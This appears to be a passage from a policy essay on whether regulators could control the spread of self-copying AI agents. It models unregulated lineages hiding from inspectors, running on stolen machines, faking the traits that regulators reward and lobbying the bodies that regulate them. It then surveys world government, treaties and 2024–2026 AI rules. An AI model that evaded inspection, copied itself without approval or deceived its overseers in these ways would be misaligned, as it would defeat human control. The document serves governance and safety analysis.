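Bostrom argues that neither policy can last if only part of the world adopts it. Banned agents could arise wherever the ban did not apply. A country that taxed its most productive agents would weaken its own economy, and selection would then act between countries. Countries that maximised output would grow faster than the rest, which would have to drop their policies or become marginal. Some might drop them early because they foresaw this.

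*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) applies the same reasoning to welfare. Countries that protected digital workers from exploitation might lose out to countries that did not, and some evolutionary pressures may be impossible to avoid without effective global coordination. In the tax example, suppose countries with 90 per cent of all agents hold growth to 8 per cent per period while agents elsewhere grow by 10 per cent. The regulated countries' share would fall to half after about 120 periods.

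Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, although he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one.

Even worldwide rules might miss a few agents. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one agent in a million belongs to an unregulated lineage. It skips the tests and taxes that others have to bear, which gives it an advantage of 0.05 in log growth per generation. It is as numerous as all the regulated agents together after

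log(999,999) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 276 generations

provided that it can get the resources. After 138 generations, half of that time, it still makes up only a thousandth of the population. Reducing the initial leak tenfold delays parity by just 46 generations, so better coverage postpones the takeover but does not prevent it unless coverage is complete.

The condition about resources may be the regulator's best opportunity, because running an agent takes far more computing power than playing a pirated film. If chipmakers and data centres refused to serve unregulated agents, the lineage would stop growing once it had used all the machines it could steal or hide. Enforcers can also keep deleting copies after a leak, and the lineage would shrink if they removed more than 4.9 per cent of the unregulated copies in every generation.

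But Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help agents escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in 1,000 unregulated copies is initially invisible to inspectors, who delete half of the visible ones in each generation. After ten generations, the unregulated population has fallen by more than 99 per cent and control appears to have worked, but half of the remaining copies are invisible. Their descendants return the unregulated population to its original share about 138 generations after inspections began, when inspectors can see almost none of it. If inspectors deleted only a tenth of the visible copies in each generation, invisible copies would take 66 generations to make up half of the survivors.

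This explains why Müller and colleagues ask for absolute control, but not how anyone could achieve it. The calculation also assumes that some copies are perfectly hidden and that hiding doesn't slow their growth. If hiding meant running slowly on stolen machines, and this reduced growth by more than 5 per cent per generation, even perfectly hidden copies would decline. Regulators can therefore tolerate some copies escaping control if they slow the growth of those copies enough.

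### How much time a regulator has

How long these processes take depends on the length of a generation. In the example that starts with one unregulated agent in a million, a regulator who noticed that agent's lineage only when it reached 1 per cent of the population would have 92 generations left before it reached half.

| Length of a generation | From one in a million to parity | From 1 per cent to parity |
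|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 276 years | 92 years |
| 3 months | 69 years | 23 years |
| 1 week | 5.3 years | 21 months |
| 1 day | 9 months | 3 months |
| 1 hour | 12 days | 4 days |

If each generation lasted three months, the unregulated lineage would grow by only about half in the two years a parliament might take to pass a law. It would overtake the regulated population before the law passed if each generation lasted a day.

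The shorter the generations, the larger the share of unregulated copies each inspection would have to remove. To cancel an advantage of 0.05 per generation, inspectors who checked once a month would have to delete about 5 per cent of unregulated copies if a generation lasted a month, but 78 per cent if it lasted a day. Automated inspectors could work faster, but the regulator would then depend on AI systems to control AI systems.

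Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, argue that regulation should begin before the danger is obvious. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also note that scientists knew before COVID-19 how new animal diseases could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. The leak example supports early monitoring, because a growing lineage is hard to notice for most of its rise. But the Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures. Keeping lineage records might easily qualify, while absolute control of all copying would need a much stronger case.

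### What each lever leaves free

| Lever | What a regulator must monitor | What stays free | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | The design and goals of every new agent | Copying of approved agents | Changes after approval, and selection among approved agents |
| Inheritance | Every lasting change, and values before and after it | The number of copies | Selection between lineages whose values already differ |
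| Replication | Running copies, or the computing power they use | Agents' goals and what they learn | Learning and redesign |
| Fitness | Each lineage's traits, income and growth | Any kind of agent, at a price | Learning and redesign, and agents that fake the rewarded trait |

Replication is the easiest to monitor because every copy has to run on a physical machine. Taxes and subsidies leave people and agents the most choice, but regulators would need to know in detail which traits help agents grow. Rules on variation and inheritance come closest to controlling values directly, but they depend most on methods for identifying an agent's values, and those methods are still unreliable.

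A regulator who could count processors but could not read agents' values would still have one useful option, lengthening the generations. A rule could, for example, let owners change each lineage's share of computing power only once a year. A lineage with an advantage of 0.05 per generation would then take 276 years to grow from a one-in-a-million share to half, however fast its members could copy themselves. Owners would have to wait up to a year to expand a better agent, and agents already running would keep learning in the meantime.

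## Who could enforce such rules worldwide?

Rules that cover only some places can be evaded, whichever of the four levers a regulator uses, so enforcement has to reach everywhere artificial agents can run. Nobody has that power today. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which might let people avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give their users a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. Separate states could agree on such bans and comply with them, which he calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals and live as they chose.

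None of these conditions guarantees that anyone will choose to steer the future. A world government, for example, might let competition continue. Assadi asks only what could free people from competitive pressure, and leaves open whether they could ever know enough about long-run consequences to steer the future.

### A world government

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly over all of civilisation, so it could forbid an advantageous practice without being outcompeted by a rival that allowed it. Bostrom's singleton is a broader category. It might be an elected world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely held that people enforced it everywhere. Bostrom thinks a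 singleton could interfere very little in its members' lives, as long as it could step in when something threatened its constitution.

Both writers see a long trend towards larger units. The most complex organisms were at first single cells, then simple multicellular bodies, then animals that live in groups. Human bands gave way to farming villages, then empires, then a world economy with one or a few superpowers. But Assadi adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that all history so far has been competition between separate groups. The trend is also weaker evidence for a global merger than it looks, because earlier mergers usually helped the merged group against outsiders. A global merger would lack that motive because no outsiders would be left.

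National elites could voluntarily and gradually hand power to global bodies. Assadi sees a hint of this in the similar rules on human cloning that very different countries have adopted. Hanson has argued that these elites are merging into a single global one, which might in time act as a kind of world government. Bostrom thinks a series of catastrophes could speed up political integration by making the disadvantages of a divided world obvious.

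Existing global bodies have little power to enforce their rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds building weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This works on a government that wants nuclear power more than nuclear weapons. An agency for artificial agents would find enforcement harder if the benefit it could withhold were worth less than breaking its rules.

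A world government might also grow out of a movement that nobody has noticed yet. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering which state will unite the Middle East and North Africa. The region's next rulers were Muslims, but Islam did not yet exist, and the obvious candidates were the Byzantine and Persian empires.

The other route is conquest. A country whose economy suddenly grew much faster than all others might become strong enough to take over the world. Assadi cites the industrial revolution, which raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 per cent. But that would require the country's output to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world's, whereas Britain's grew about 17-fold. Repeating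 Britain's rise would take the country to about 76 per cent. AI that improved itself might produce the larger jump, but several countries might also accelerate at nearly the same time and leave the balance of power unchanged.

Military technology could make such a lead unnecessary. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the others without being much richer. Bostrom and colleagues mention preferring paths of AI development that would give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination were about to fail catastrophically.

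Apart from the dangers of tyranny and decay, Assadi's main doubt is how long a world government would last. If it broke up, selection would resume among the successor states. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years, a government that lasted a million years would have ruled for a thousandth of that time.

### Agreements between separate states

Competition between states is a collective action problem, in which each actor gets the whole benefit of an action but shares the harm with everyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that only a state could solve such problems, by managing a shared resource itself or dividing it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that solved them without state management or private property.

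In one of Ostrom's cases, fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences. They divided the waters into numbered places, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another, and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced this themselves with almost no extra effort, because a cheat who took a better place would probably meet the boat whose turn it was.

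Violations would be harder to notice with artificial agents. A country that secretly ran ten times its permitted number of agents would not get in anyone's way, at least at first. To apply the lesson of Alanya to AI, negotiators would need to rely less on trust than on designing rules whose violation another party would notice in the ordinary course of business. Limits on chips come closer to meeting this requirement than limits on copies of software, because somebody has to manufacture, sell and power the chips.

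As a global example, Assadi points to the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments answered to no higher authority, yet they restricted CFCs by treaty. This is good evidence that sovereign states can give up a profitable technology together. But manufacturers could stay in business by switching to other chemicals, whereas a state that gave up its fastest-growing agents might lose wealth and military strength and have nothing to replace them.

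### How AI could make agreements easier

Assadi follows the political scientist James Fearon in asking why rational states fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by going to war. If both believe the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the first can expect 50 units from fighting and the second 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war.

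Now suppose each side has secret weapons and overrates itself. The first puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, and the second puts its own at 60. They expect 70 and 50 units from fighting, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Talks on limiting artificial agents could fail in the same way if each government believed its agents were ahead and it would win an unrestricted race.

Revealing the secrets would solve the problem but might give away the advantage. The United States, for example, could hardly prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy to find them. Assadi suggests that cryptography might help. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, the owner of a data centre might use one to show that its machines had run only licensed agents, without disclosing the agents'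 parameters. AI assistants could also help leaders to foresee consequences and keep their tempers. In Assadi's example, the governments of Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided the First World War if they had understood that it would not be a limited war.

Even well-informed states may be unable to commit themselves to keeping an agreement. If the stronger state in the example receives 60 per cent of the territory, it becomes stronger still and can return with new demands. For climate treaties, Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed that each country pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if it breaks the agreement. Assadi would extend this to other treaties. Some escrow services already use cryptography instead of a bank or a court, though they now mostly serve criminals.

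How large the deposit must be depends on inspection. If a cheat keeps its gains even when inspectors catch it, the deposit works only when

deposit > gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection

If a country could gain $10 billion by letting unlicensed agents spread, and inspectors had a 40% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $25 billion to deter it. With a 10% chance, the deposit would have to exceed $100 billion. Better verification therefore reduces the deposit needed. No deposit would deter a government that expected cheating to give it control of the world.

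Another idea, which Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman, is the "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together to enforce their agreement by itself. The parties would have to be sure that none of them had sabotaged it, which could be hard. In 2015 the organisers of the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked for nuclear disarmament verification software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly favoured one side. The program had to compare a measurement of a supposed warhead with a reference and answer only yes or no. The winner's code altered the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. A stricter programming language might have blocked this trick, but the parties could still misunderstand what their shared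 program did.

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to need no such devices. Two systems could show each other their code and prove that they would keep a promise, or alter themselves so that they could not break it. Bostrom similarly describes how agents could commit permanently to an alliance if minds could be scanned and motives controlled. He imagines that agents who value leisure and consciousness might bargain their way into the coalition that wins a future war, and that the coalition would then protect them forever. He considers the war wasteful because the surviving alliance would be a singleton that its members could have formed without fighting.

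Assadi is not convinced that machines will coordinate so easily. If future systems are larger versions of present ones, they may understand their own parameters about as poorly as people understand human brains. Competition might push systems to redesign themselves so that partners could read them, but technology might also make them better at deception. An agent that shows its code also has to prove that it runs that code. Negotiators would be unwise to base a treaty on transparency between AI systems until someone has shown that it works against an opponent trying to cheat.

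Agreement would be easier if the parties wanted the same things. Assadi considers several ways this might happen. Political opponents may disagree mainly about facts, which better research could settle. Moral views might converge because there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, or because people who reflect carefully reach the same conclusions. Growing wealth might also make conflict less attractive, since rich people gain little from an extra dollar and have much to lose.

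The argument from wealth depends on human psychology, as Assadi recognises, and it is least reliable for the agents that most need regulating. A lineage that wants only to expand does not become satisfied as it grows richer, so more resources remain worth fighting for. If states delay until such agents hold much of the world's wealth, they will be negotiating with parties less inclined to compromise.

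### Communities that rivals cannot conquer

The remaining condition requires neither a world government nor a treaty, because a community can adopt a less productive way of life and still survive if attacking it is hopeless. Assadi's precedent is the foragers of remote islands. Farmers could not reach them for thousands of years, so the sea protected them from competition as well as a strong fortress would have. The Andamanese in the Indian Ocean may be an example, and some of them still live by foraging.

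This protection came from geography, and it weakened once ships could cross the ocean. A future community relying on distance would have to know that no comparable invention was coming. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will provide security in tens of billions of years, when it cuts groups of galaxies off from one another. Communities with unusual values could compete hard until then and live as they wished afterwards, much like Shulman's patient colonists. They would have to give up present consumption for an extremely long time, which Assadi doubts people would do.

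Weapons can sometimes provide security sooner. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. This counts against Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution, because a community with strong enough defences could survive even if it produced less than its rivals. But it would still own a shrinking share of the world.

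For artificial agents, a secure border solves only part of the problem. A community that could defend itself would not have to persuade the rest of the world to adopt its rules, but its own agents would go on competing with one another, and foreign software can arrive through a network without an invasion. Its government would therefore still need domestic rules on copying and a way to keep foreign copies out.

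### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions were absent. Anyone who accepts that it would then be inevitable can calculate a minimum probability for it:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

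The right-hand side is the probability that all three conditions are missing. Suppose, for illustration, that someone estimates the three factors at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is 0.336, so this person should think the probability of an evolutionary future is at least about 34 per cent.

The figure of 34 per cent is a minimum because a condition may hold and still go unused. In the example, the probability that at least one condition holds is about 66 per cent. If competition still decided the outcome in a quarter of those cases, the total probability of it doing so would rise to 50 per cent. Human extinction or a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI could also come first. If the chance of that were 10 per cent, Assadi's correction would lower the minimum from 34 to 30 per cent.

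The second and third factors are easy to get wrong because they apply to worlds in which the earlier conditions have already failed. If distrust prevented a world government, it would probably damage treaties too. Ignoring this would make the bound too low.

Assadi concludes that dismissing the danger requires very confident beliefs about the future. The confidence required is slightly lower than that suggests. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a world government, 80 per cent sure of strong coordination if that fails, and 80 per cent sure of defence if both fail can put the risk at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, at most. But only an unusually optimistic person would still be 80 per cent sure of defence after the first two had failed.

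The premise of inevitability is more doubtful than the multiplication. Assadi himself observes that rapid technological change interrupts selection, and patient agents with different aims might compete equally well. If competition without any of the three conditions led to an evolutionary future only half the time, the bound in the first example would fall to 17 per cent. The formula only organises the beliefs a person already holds about politics and technology.

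### Rules on replication in December 2026

The clearest limit on self-copying comes from scientists with no legal authority. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together researchers from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adopted in Beijing, states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The limit covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would restrict inheritance as well as replication. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signers included the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

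To enforce it, they also proposed that governments register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that developers be required to demonstrate that their systems could not cross the line. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials responded with enthusiasm when the scientists presented the red lines to them. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for an international body that could eventually verify compliance.

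Governments took up the subject two months after the Beijing meeting, in weaker terms. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), ministers recognised that AI able to replicate and adapt without human permission could pose severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations took part. They agreed to develop shared risk thresholds but did not prohibit anything.

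Sixteen technology companies promised at the same summit not to deploy systems whose risks they could not keep within limits, according to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*. The companies chose the limits themselves and can revise them. Air and colleagues reported, for example, that Anthropic and OpenAI have since given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules.

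The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these instruments with legal force. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, lists among the risks of advanced models that they may copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains the purpose of a law and does not itself forbid anything. The binding duty is more general, and requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A company could break this duty by ignoring the danger of self-replication, but a model is not illegal merely because it can copy itself. The European Commission considers that the Act's rules also apply to AI agents, although the Act does not define agents as a separate category.

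Enforcement of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The office may carry out its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

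Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, reaches beyond Europe but binds nobody. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list of signers from the Canadian prime minister's office:

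- The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Four non-governmental organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Japan took part in the meeting, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it as an endorser, but the Canadian list omits it.

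ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the promises. Developers promise to disclose known risks, give qualified outside testers access and build in ways to interrupt their models. The signers will create a common evaluation framework that covers loss of control, and will warn one another of serious incidents. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Shutdown mechanisms and early warnings would help against a spreading lineage of agents, but none of the listed promises limits copying. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

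On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked all member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. It would include "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested beginning with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight, Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports. His term ends this year, so his successor would have to finish the work.

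| Text | Who adopted it | Provision closest to replication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | Individual scientists | No self-copying without human approval and help | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 nations | Recognises replication without permission as a possible severe risk | None |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | European Union | Providers must address loss of control | Binding, with fines |
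| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 other organisations | Tests for loss of control, and ways to interrupt models | None |
| UN framework, proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | Undecided | None |

These arrangements fall well short of strong multilateral coordination. The Paris signers have no fixed number of licences and no way to catch cheats, both of which the fishers of Alanya had. The IAEA can check for violations of a specific prohibition in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no comparable prohibition exists for artificial agents, so inspectors would not know what counted as a violation.

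The largest gap is the absence of the two leading AI powers. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", as Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports. He then gathered technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. But in June his administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, SecurityWeek reported, so it will restrict AI when it sees a national interest. Some American lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models. Neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from agents that obey nobody, so a treaty on replication might begin from their shared interest in control.

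European enforcement would be hard to extend to such agents. The Act works through providers, which have offices, revenue and customers to lose. A lineage that copied itself onto stolen machines would have no provider to fine, and investigators would first have to trace its origin. Governments could instead act against the owners of the hardware, but they would need cooperation wherever the machines stood. Bostrom and colleagues recommend gaining the necessary experience by working on existing global problems. At one generation a week, an unregulated lineage would go through 52 generations in the year that Guterres allowed for drafting a framework. With an advantage of 0.05 per generation, it would grow about 13-fold relative to its rivals in that time.

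## Could the regulation do more harm than the drift?

An authority able to stop selection among artificial agents everywhere would have more control over the future than any government has had. Hanson expects such an authority to decay, and Caplan fears it could become a tyranny nobody could overthrow. Critics also doubt that such an authority would work, or that value drift is bad enough to justify trying.

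### A new purpose for regulation

In "Regulating Infinity" (2014), Hanson described stopping changes in what people value as a new purpose for regulation. He expected conflicts over values between generations to get worse, because longer lives would make more generations overlap while values changed ever faster. It may also become easier to alter values directly, for example by rewiring brains. He counted AI systems as descendants whose values might change especially easily.

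Some futurists wanted to solve the problem by letting one superintelligent computer rule the world. Hanson compared them to people around 1900 who believed that large organisations could cure inequality and waste, and welcomed what became totalitarian states. He thought people could not yet coordinate well enough to control values across generations. Even if they could, he doubted that the benefits would outweigh the harms, since industries capture regulators and regulation slows innovation.

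In *On Evolved Values*, he saw only one way to avoid descendants who simply want more descendants, which was to stop evolution or nearly stop it. This would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met others that had gone on evolving. He did not think it was worth doing.

The arrival of aliens is the weakest part of this objection. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Hanson puts such meetings about a billion years away. A policy that worked until then would have lasted more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. Most proposals are also less drastic than stopping evolution. A limit on copying would still let agents learn and people change their minds. But Bostrom's point about partial coverage still applies, so even a narrow rule needs a body that can enforce it everywhere.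 Hanson doubts that such a body would keep functioning.

### Why a global regulator might decay

Software is one of Hanson's main examples of decay. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, its once separate parts come to depend on one another, so each change disturbs more of the program and takes more work. The programmers make fewer changes, and eventually somebody writes a replacement from scratch. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson sees a similar pattern in legal systems, which grow more tangled unless someone simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. The economist Mancur Olson described a political cause. According to the blog Isegoria's summary, interest groups that benefit from existing arrangements accumulate, make regulation more complex and slow the adoption of new technology.

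Yet life as a whole has become more capable, and so have industries with many competing firms. Hanson observes in *What Makes Stuff Rot?* that competitive fields often improve even though each competitor rises and then declines, as new versions replace worn-out ones. Suppose an agency loses 1 per cent of its effectiveness every year. If a fresh rival takes over every 20 years, effectiveness never falls below 82 per cent of the original level. Without a replacement, it falls to 37 per cent after a century. A global body has no outside rival, and if it can silence critics, it may survive for a very long time in poor condition. In *The Modern Mind's Fatal Flaw* (2026), Hanson calls Darwinian evolution the only force against decay that anyone has seen.

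The evidence that systems decay with age is mixed. Hanson cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues in which premodern states became more fragile with age, and research showing that older firms grow more slowly. But he also cites data in which a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, whereas one would expect it to rise if firms steadily wore out. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he also grants that species able to live in many environments seem to keep their ability to adapt over vast periods, perhaps because evolution has continually devoted substantial resources to preventing decay. If so, decay is not inevitable.

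A reader of Overcoming Bias argues that people can maintain a system without any contest for survival. For about ten years he ran an email system for part of the chemical company DuPont. Engineers replaced the hardware and the operating system more than once, and the service kept working because he had set a specification and someone funded the upkeep. It ended when the manufacturer stopped investing in the product, and his users moved to a rival. The example shows that maintenance can work, but its ending supports Hanson's case, because nobody could switch to another world regulator if its funders lost interest.

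Hanson asks whether a very simple system with few connections between its parts might escape decay. An agency that only licensed copies and counted processors would be closer to such a system than a full government would. But agents and their owners would keep finding ways around its rules, and officials would keep adding exceptions and patches, as programmers do with software.

### Hanson's turn to deliberate steering

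For about three years Hanson has worried more about drift in human culture than about AI, and in *My Politics* (2026) he calls cultural drift the world's biggest problem. He argues that until a few centuries ago the world had many cultures that changed slowly and competed harshly, so harmful habits disappeared along with the groups that had them. Today there are fewer cultures, selection among them is weaker, and they change faster. Norms can therefore move away from what keeps a society going, and he regards falling fertility as a symptom.

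Hanson has moved some way towards favouring the control he used to doubt. He once compared humanity to a swimmer clinging to a log in a wide, fast river at night, who should look out for rocks instead of wishing for a different river (*Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*). In *The End of Culture*, from July 2026, he wants to replace accidental selection of culture with "deliberate steering". People would have to learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments, and come to value the long-run survival of their own societies. One candidate is futarchy, a form of government he invented, in which people choose the goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. He admits in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* that even this might fail, because the best experts have little idea how policy could change a culture cheaply. In October Hanson (2026) still warned that civilisations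 may go on rising and falling unless people find ways other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation.

But Hanson wants to steer towards whatever survives rather than preserve present values, and for AI he still prefers competition. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he warns that people could block adaptation among AIs by protecting them from the market or by passing laws that bind them to human culture. One reader asked why anyone should want more adaptive AIs if the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. Hanson can accept that risk more easily than most, because he regards AIs as humanity's main descendants and cares little what they are made of. For people who want humans to keep a place in the future, the reader's question is a serious objection to leaving AI to the market.

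Hanson also sees less urgency than others do. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* (2026), he notes that present language models seem more law-abiding and more respectful of people than most humans, and that people can correct the models while people remain in control. He expects change to speed up once AIs dominate, but thinks this is many decades away. If he is right, regulators have time to learn before they build anything global. However, success rates in Air and colleagues' replication tests have risen steeply, which suggests that his timetable is too slow for at least one of the relevant abilities.

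### A tyranny without rivals

A world government could be dangerous because it is competent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose assigned goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent any rival from arising while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. An incompetent world government would probably not last long enough to do this.

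Caplan came to a similar worry by asking why totalitarian regimes have been so short-lived. Military defeat ended Hitler's rule, but the Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. On Econlib (2005), he explained that such regimes face a dilemma, because future leaders who see the outside world may lose faith in the system, but keeping them isolated makes the country fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that it could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even help, since "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow.

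Caplan therefore saw great danger both in technology that solves the problem of succession and in political movement towards world government. Worldwide control of artificial agents could combine the two, especially if the regulator relied on agents that do not age and that it could restore to an earlier state. In a later Econlib post (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

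Defenders of global institutions have several answers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a would-be tyrant has a lot to accomplish, since he must dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. One of Caplan's readers argued that a carefully planned world constitution could divide power, and that a despot with no foreign enemy would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers. Another replied that governments already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also stresses that people harmed by a world government could not move elsewhere.

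In *World Government*, Hanson suggests that a first attempt at world government would probably promise too much, make people visibly worse off and collapse. Such a failure would limit the danger of tyranny, but it would also discredit global rules on AI just when they might be needed. He advises people who want a world government to improve methods of governing first.

The best reply to Caplan is that refusing global control has risks too. Bostrom, whom *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes and disputes, argues that global governance would protect against many kinds of civilisational disaster, though he doesn't deny that it could turn totalitarian. AI may also concentrate power without any world government. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns that this could undermine vital political institutions,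 and he recommends strengthening their local foundations. He also looks for ways to raise safety standards without formal regulation.

Caplan's argument is strong against a single sovereign but much weaker against an inspection treaty. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a government, and its members still have armies and rivals. Assadi suggests that agreements between states may be a more promising aim than a world government. An inspection body becomes dangerous in Caplan's sense if it can enforce its decisions against every state at once, and complete coverage would seem to require that power.

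### Selection for pleasing the regulator

Wherever someone decides which agents may reproduce, selection will favour those that can influence the decision, as Hanson predicts. Suppose officials allocate computing power, and one lineage uses 5 per cent of its resources to win them over. If they give it 10 per cent more computing power in return, it leaves 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 copies for every copy a rival leaves. It would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 209 generations.

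Human owners would have the same incentive before any agent did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how companies that profit from replacing people with AI would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, then grow richer under the resulting policies. A regulator of replication would be an obvious target for this influence, because its decisions would determine the size of every lineage.

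In the example, lobbying is no longer worthwhile once it brings less than 5.3 per cent more computing power. A designer could try to keep the gain below that level by giving officials less discretion. Under a lottery like the one at Alanya, no lineage could improve its chances by winning over officials. The shares would still change by chance. If officials drew 1,000 permits in proportion to current holdings, a lineage with half of them would typically gain or lose about 16 at each draw. Only a fixed quota for each lineage would prevent this, but it would also protect the worst lineages.

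If the rules are fixed, agents will compete to influence whoever can rewrite them. One answer is to make the rules very hard to amend. Another reader of Overcoming Bias observes that the Amish do not edit their rules. When members disagree, the congregation splits and both halves keep the rules. Bitcoin split in a similar way. But under a global regulator, a dissenting group would have nowhere to go, and rules that nobody can amend will fail when agents find a new way to multiply. Several regional regulators that enforced one minimum rule would preserve some choice, and an agent would have to win over more than one of them. The regulators would also have to watch one another for leaks.

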